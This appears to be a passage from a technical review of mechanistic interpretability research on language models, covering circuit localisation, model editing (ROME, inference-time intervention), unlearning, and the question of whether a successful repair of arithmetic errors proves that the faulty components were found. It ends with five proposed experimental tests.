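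This gap is large enough to rule out the idea that any sparse ablation works. The paper doesn't make clear whether the search could replace the random rows with others, and what else the gap shows depends on this. If it could, it should often have found a good circuit, since a random mask closes less than 1% of the rows and is otherwise the same as a normal starting point. Yet all ten masks scored 0% on one kind of problem in Llama, which would mean that the search depends heavily on where it starts. If the random rows were fixed, the experiment compares rows chosen by an intensive search with rows chosen at random, and the search's rows should do better even if they have no special connection to the error.

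Liu and colleagues switched the random rows off but did not retrain them, so the experiment does not show whether retraining the error circuit works better than retraining other rows. Nur'aini and colleagues made that comparison for attention heads and found that the choice of heads mattered much less than training only a few.

### The same problems in other words

A circuit might depend on the wording of the problems used to find it. To check, Liu and colleagues had Gemini reword all the problems without changing their numbers, logic or answers, then switched off the original circuits without searching for new ones. Accuracy rose for all ten kinds of problem, by an average of 15.0 points for Qwen and 46.2 for Llama.

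For Llama, this is good evidence that the circuits affect more than a particular phrasing. They worked almost as well as before on the problems about percentage risk and unit prices. Qwen's circuits lost most of their effect. Switching off the circuit corrected an average of about a sixth of the reworded problems that Qwen still failed, compared with about two thirds for Llama. On the misleading-premise problems, the new wording alone raised Qwen's accuracy from 2% to 28%, and switching off the circuit then added only 14 points, so the original phrasing was evidently much of what made those problems hard for Qwen.

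When Liu and colleagues reran the whole search on two reworded sets per model, the new circuits reached 94% to 96%. For Qwen, they contained about twice as many rows as the original ones. The paper doesn't report how many of the original rows they shared. If they shared most of them, the same mechanism is probably responsible for both versions of a problem, with some additions for the new wording, but if they shared few, the search found a separate solution for each wording.

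### Repairing one error after another

Developers usually discover errors over time, so Liu and colleagues also repaired the five kinds of problem one by one, each time starting from the previously repaired model. The average accuracy over the five sets rose from 1.8% to 90.8% for Qwen and from 19.6% to 92.6% for Llama. Later repairs did little harm to earlier ones, and no set lost more than eight percentage points after its own repair. These figures are again for the full sets with circuits switched off.

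The benchmark scores, which they measured after retraining, show a higher cost for Llama:

| After five repairs | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 80% → 80% | 73% → 76% |
| MATH-500 | 75% → 75% | 48% → 42% |
| BBH arithmetic | 98% → 94% | 73% → 67% |
| Eight other tests | 66.6% → 66.3% | 62.4% → 60.4% |

Llama lost six points on MATH-500 while improving on GSM8K, so the repairs may have made it better at easy problems but worse at harder ones. The repairs probably also changed more of Llama than of Qwen. The circuits that Liu and colleagues found separately for the five kinds of problem add up to 3.2% of Llama's rows and 1.7% of Qwen's, if none overlap. A developer who kept repairing errors this way would gradually retrain more of the model, and after each repair would have to check harder tasks as well as the errors already corrected.

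## Whether a successful repair shows that the fault was found

When Liu and colleagues switched off fewer than 1% of a model's MLP rows, most of its wrong answers to one kind of problem became right. This does not necessarily mean that those rows caused the errors. The same caution applies whenever researchers silence or train certain components, see an error go away, and conclude that those components were at fault.

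### What the argument takes for granted

The step from repair to cause is only safe if several things are true:

- The repair removed a faulty computation and did not just outweigh it. In the earlier example with scores of 3 and 4, doubling the sound components corrected the answer without touching the faulty ones.
- The components were already doing something wrong, and did not just learn a new function during the repair.
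- The same treatment would have failed elsewhere in the model.
- The failed examples have a common cause.

How much a success should change a researcher's mind depends mostly on how often the treatment works in the wrong place. Let $C$ be the chosen components. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{fault in } C \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{fault elsewhere} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{fault in } C)}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{fault elsewhere})} \times \frac{P(\text{fault in } C)}{P(\text{fault elsewhere})}.$$

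If treating the faulty components always works and treating sound ones works one time in five, a success multiplies by five the odds that the treated components are the faulty ones. If treating sound ones also always works, a success is no evidence of where the fault is.

A successful repair is weaker evidence that the fault was found when the method searched for the components to change. A method that keeps adjusting its selection until the answers improve will probably succeed, at least on the examples it searched with, whether or not a faulty circuit exists.

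### Overwriting a fact in the wrong layer

The best-known evidence against the argument comes from attempts to change what a model says about a single fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by changing the down matrix $W$ of one MLP block. It treats $W$ as a memory. The activations of the block's neurons at the last token of the subject's name form a key $\mathbf{k}$, and the memory returns $W\mathbf{k}$. ROME finds a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that would make the model give the new answer, then replaces $W$ with

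$$W' = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v} - W\mathbf{k})\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k})^{\top}}{\mathbf{k}^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}},$$

where $C$ records how keys vary over a large body of text. Multiplying by $\mathbf{k}$ gives $W'\mathbf{k} = \mathbf{v}$, so the block now returns the new value for this subject. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the disturbance to other keys small.

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, restored the original activations in a few adjacent layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. On average over many facts, restoring early-to-middle layers recovered the most probability, and ROME by default edits layer 6 of the 28 in GPT-J, a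 model with 6 billion weights.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J stated correctly and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, at nine layers in turn. If the location matters, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

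These percentages are less decisive than they look, because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failures at the last layer. For repair, the high success rate matters more, because it means that ROME could overwrite a fact at almost any layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of it.

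Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit. Two of these kinds resemble the repairs in the previous sections: erasing a fact by lowering the probability of its answer, and amplifying a fact by raising that probability. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

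Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They think tracing correctly finds where the model carries information, but that this doesn't show where an edit would work best. Their experiments cover short English prompts, whole layers and models of up to 6 billion weights. A search for individual rows that cause arithmetic errors might therefore be a better guide to where to edit, but that would need separate evidence.

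### Random heads that work as well as chosen ones

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that if the intervention is weak, a comparison with random components can give the wrong answer about whether the fault was found.

Inference-time intervention is Li and colleagues' method for making a model more truthful. It trains a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell true answers from false ones, picks the heads whose classifiers are most accurate, and adds a fixed vector to their outputs. Wang and Veitch applied it to the 16 heads it picked from the 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, then to 16 random sets of 16 heads, and scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA. Intervening on the chosen heads gave far better scores than the random sets did ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

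Next, they trained the edit instead of using a fixed vector. In each layer, the new residual stream was

$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + (\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{o}) \sum_{h \in S} W_h \mathbf{b}_h,$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the stream without the edit, $\mathbf{o}$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, $S$ is the set of heads to edit, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream. Training adjusted $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}_h$ to make truthful answers more probable than false ones. With this stronger edit, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as editing every head in the model. So did many of the random sets, including ones that had done nothing before.

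Editing 16 heads might allow almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also edited 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as editing every head, and the classifiers had selected none of the five. Even if editing the right head always worked, a success rate of 5 in 24 for other heads means that one successful edit would multiply the odds that the head is the right one by less than five. A successful edit to a set of 16 heads would hardly change the odds that it is the right set.

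The chosen heads had done better at first because they were selected using the same activations that produced the fixed vector, so the vector was poor wherever the classifier worked badly. Liu and colleagues' random masks could have a similar problem, since rows that correct nothing when silenced might still correct a lot when trained.

The one remaining difference Wang and Veitch found was that the chosen heads were slightly better than random ones at raising the probability of true answers in a multiple-choice test, though not at producing truthful text. They see no useful sense in which a behaviour is located in a particular place if editing a random place works just as well.

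The result may not carry over fully to mathematical errors. Making a model more truthful on this benchmark may need only a general shift in how it answers, which many heads could produce, while correcting a sum requires a different number each time. The "single-head" edit can also draw on other heads, because the formula limits where the edit writes but still lets $\mathbf{a}$ read the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer.

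### A patch that did not undo the damage

Even a repair in the right place may not reverse what went wrong. In a small independent experiment on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, the experimenter created a fault by setting one particular weight in an early MLP down matrix to zero. The model's loss on ordinary text rose from 2.86 to 7.97, and the model began to repeat itself endlessly. The experimenter then froze all the weights and trained a correction to the row containing the zeroed weight, using the intact model's predictions as the target. After 400 steps, the loss was down to 3.23, so the patch had removed about 93% of the increase.

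Training produced a different repair from the obvious one of restoring the missing weight. The patch changed many entries of the row. As a vector, it was nearly three times as long as the original row, and its cosine similarity with that row was only about 0.13. Keeping only the 16 largest entries made the model much worse again.

The cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. The rest of the row was still in place, so a perfect repair would have had a single nonzero entry, which could also point in a different direction from the whole row. The patch did not restore the missing weight and needed many other entries, which is better evidence. Someone who saw only the patch could not have worked out that the fault was one deleted weight.

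This was a single run, and the experimenter did not try other rows, so it does not show whether the patch had to be in that row. It is still a clear case of a repair that worked without reversing the fault.

### When the right place made a difference

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply to Hase and colleagues. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but attribute this to what it measures. A method that measures only the final output tends to find components that extract a fact from the residual stream and turn it into an answer, much as the Name Mover Heads do with names. Changing these components can hide the fact while leaving it in the model. Guo and colleagues therefore searched for the MLP layers that look up the fact.

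To find where a model looks up which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the model's activations after each layer. They treated the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply as the location of the lookup. They then trained only the MLP blocks in those layers to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The comparisons included training components chosen by causal tracing, training random components with the same number of trainable weights, and training the whole model.

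Edits to the lookup layers were more thorough. When the question became multiple choice, models edited there chose the new sport more often than models edited using any other selection of components, by a margin of over 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This restored as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After the tracing-based edits, classifiers could also still identify the original sport almost perfectly from activations in the early layers.

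This is the best evidence that finding the right mechanism can improve a repair, because the random components had equally many weights and received the same training. But when the edit covered every athlete in one sport, most selections did about equally well. The retraining test was informative on only one task, since on the others the facts came back too easily or hardly at all. The lookup layers were also whole MLP blocks that researchers had picked using an existing theory of how models recall facts. An automatic search for rows whose removal improves the final answer is more like the output-based methods that did badly here.

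Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers usually judge one localisation method by comparing it with another. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, point out that this is circular, and avoid the problem by choosing the location in advance. They further trained two OLMo models on invented people's personal details. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups.

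One existing method, SimNPO, made the smaller model forget email addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the right weights, but SimNPO barely targeted those weights. Boglioni and colleagues measured the chance that a random weight from the right set showed more sign of the unlearning than a random weight from outside it. The chance was 51.5% for SimNPO and 91.5% for the oracle, where 50% would mean no targeting. A model can therefore stop giving an answer almost completely even though training has mostly changed the wrong weights.

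The difference appeared when they tried to recover the addresses by fine-tuning the models on other people's details. The oracle's models leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO worked just as well for phone numbers and driving licence numbers. The oracle also used a different training objective, so its advantage can't be attributed to location alone. Running the oracle's objective on an equal number of wrong weights would separate the effect of location from that of the objective.

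*LACUNA* supports localisation only if knowing where information is stored tells researchers which weights to train, and a later experiment casts doubt on that. In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), researchers could accurately identify where they had planted information, but this did not predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights depended on the training objective and on the kind of personal detail. The researchers conclude that location is useful evidence but not enough to decide what to edit.

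The circuit can also change during the repair. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits for skills that depend on attention heads change drastically as training updates the model, so a circuit found beforehand may be a poor guide to later updates. A repair that takes hundreds of steps could leave the model with a different circuit from the one the researchers located.

### Less damage is a separate benefit

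Finding a circuit could be useful even if it doesn't cause the error, because training only that circuit may protect the model's other abilities. Papers often present evidence of this benefit as if it showed that the circuit causes the error.

*CoME* (2025) describes an editing method that removes an outdated fact while inserting the new one, and limits the removal to the small share of parameters that seem to hold the old fact. Without that limit, the edits worked almost as well but did much more harm to unrelated facts. The limit may help because it picks out where the old knowledge is stored, as the paper suggests, or simply because changing fewer parameters disturbs the model less. Comparing the limit with no limit cannot settle which explanation is right.

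In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) make a comparison that can help show whether a successful repair found the fault. They tested their circuit-restricted tuning mainly on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and included a control that trains random heads from outside the circuit. The circuits had about 63 of the model's 512 heads, and every control had the same number. The table shows how much of its accuracy on Indonesian the model lost when they silenced each set of heads. It also shows the model's accuracy after training at classifying sentiment in the four new languages, sentiment in Indonesian, and emotions and topics.

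| Weights trained | Accuracy lost when silenced | New languages | Indonesian | Emotions | Topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49.8% | 73.5% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Circuit heads | 52.8% | 54.4% | 69.5% | 40.2% | 69.3% |
| Random other heads | 14.1% | 53.6% | 70.3% | 36.1% | 64.3% |
| Near-zero heads | 1.8% | 50.5% | 65.5% | 39.4% | 58.7% |
| LoRA | – | 50.3% | 73.0% | 41.1% | 48.5% |
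| All | – | 55.3% | 62.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |

Silencing the heads that the search found did nearly four times as much damage as silencing random ones, so by the usual standard the search clearly found the right heads. Yet training the random heads improved performance in the new languages almost as much as training the heads the search found. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, silencing the circuit removed 53.9% of the accuracy and silencing random heads only 4.3%, but training either set brought accuracy in the new languages to 58.7%. Nur'aini and colleagues distinguish between editing a mechanism the model already uses and recruiting spare capacity for the task. Which of these happened can't be determined from the trained model's accuracy.

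The circuit protected other abilities somewhat better in the smaller model, by about four points on emotions and five on topics. In the larger model, it was three points better on emotions but two points worse on topics. Training all the weights severely damaged other abilities in both models, though Nur'aini and colleagues did not tune the settings for that method separately. Prakash and colleagues trained without a mask but with early stopping, and this did little damage.

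There is good evidence that restricting an update can prevent damage, and weaker, mixed evidence that restricting it to the circuit prevents more damage. Neither is much help in judging whether the fault was found. Guo and colleagues' results are more relevant, because they checked both whether the model gave the new answer and whether it still contained the old one.

### Five tests of a claimed fault

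Researchers could run five tests to show that they found the cause of an error and not only a way to correct it.

To test a repair on new errors of the same kind, researchers set aside some failed problems before they search for the fault, and report the score on those alone. They should vary the numbers and wording, and include similar problems that the model already solves, in case the repair has taught it a shortcut such as always adding 1.

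**Random components with equally many trainable weights** should come from the same matrices and layers as the circuit and receive the same training, with the learning rate chosen just as carefully. A stricter test repeats the whole search with the original circuit excluded. If the search finds another set of components that works as well, the original circuit was not the only place where the repair could be made.

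If an unrestricted update on the same data corrects as many errors as one limited to the chosen components, the gain comes from the data and the loss function. Choosing those components has at most helped protect the model's other abilities.

To test whether a repair found the fault, researchers need to create the error in a run that would otherwise go right. Restoring the old weights is not enough, since undoing any successful repair brings back the error. Suppose that a model treats "20% off" as \$20 off but understands "one fifth off". The researchers could record the outputs of the suspected rows while the model wrongly answers \$280 for a \$300 item at "20% off", then copy those outputs into a run on a \$200 item at "one fifth off". If the outputs encode the misreading, the answer should change from \$160 to \$180, which is \$20 off. If it becomes \$280, the rows were only passing on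 a number that the model had already computed.

An account of the fault should let researchers predict where else the unmodified model will fail. For example, a model that reads percentages as dollars should price a \$50 item at \$30 instead of \$40 after a 20% discount, but get a \$100 item right. The suspected rows should also behave differently on problems that the model is about to get wrong. Wang and colleagues made this kind of prediction for GPT-2 small when they repeated the second name.

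Here is how the two repair methods fare:

| Test | Constructive Circuit Amplification | RESCUE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New errors of the same kind | Partly: new versions of the problems, but one score for those the model used to solve and those it failed | Partly: new and reworded variants, but the scores include problems from the search |
| Equal-sized random sets, trained | No | No: the random masks only switched rows off |
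| Unrestricted update on the same data | Yes: it worked about as well | Partly: LoRA on the same failures, with one run that probably went wrong |
| Putting the fault back | No | No |
| Predicting new errors | No | No |

The most informative result from Prakash and colleagues is that an unrestricted update, trained without their mask, corrected the errors equally well. This leaves little reason to think that the errors came from the components the mask selected. It doesn't rule this out, because unrestricted training may have relied mainly on the same components. They could check this by comparing the mask with the weights that changed most in unrestricted training.

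Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim and have stronger evidence for it. Switching rows off adds no new weights, so their ablation results are better evidence than any retraining result could be that those rows help cause the wrong answers. But a row can help cause a wrong answer by tipping a close decision or by passing on a mistake from an attention head. The most useful next experiment would be to retrain the rows in their 40 random masks on the same corrected solutions, which would take little extra work because the masks already exist. If the model then solved new problems as well as it did after retraining of the error circuit, the success of the retraining would no longer be evidence for where the fault was.
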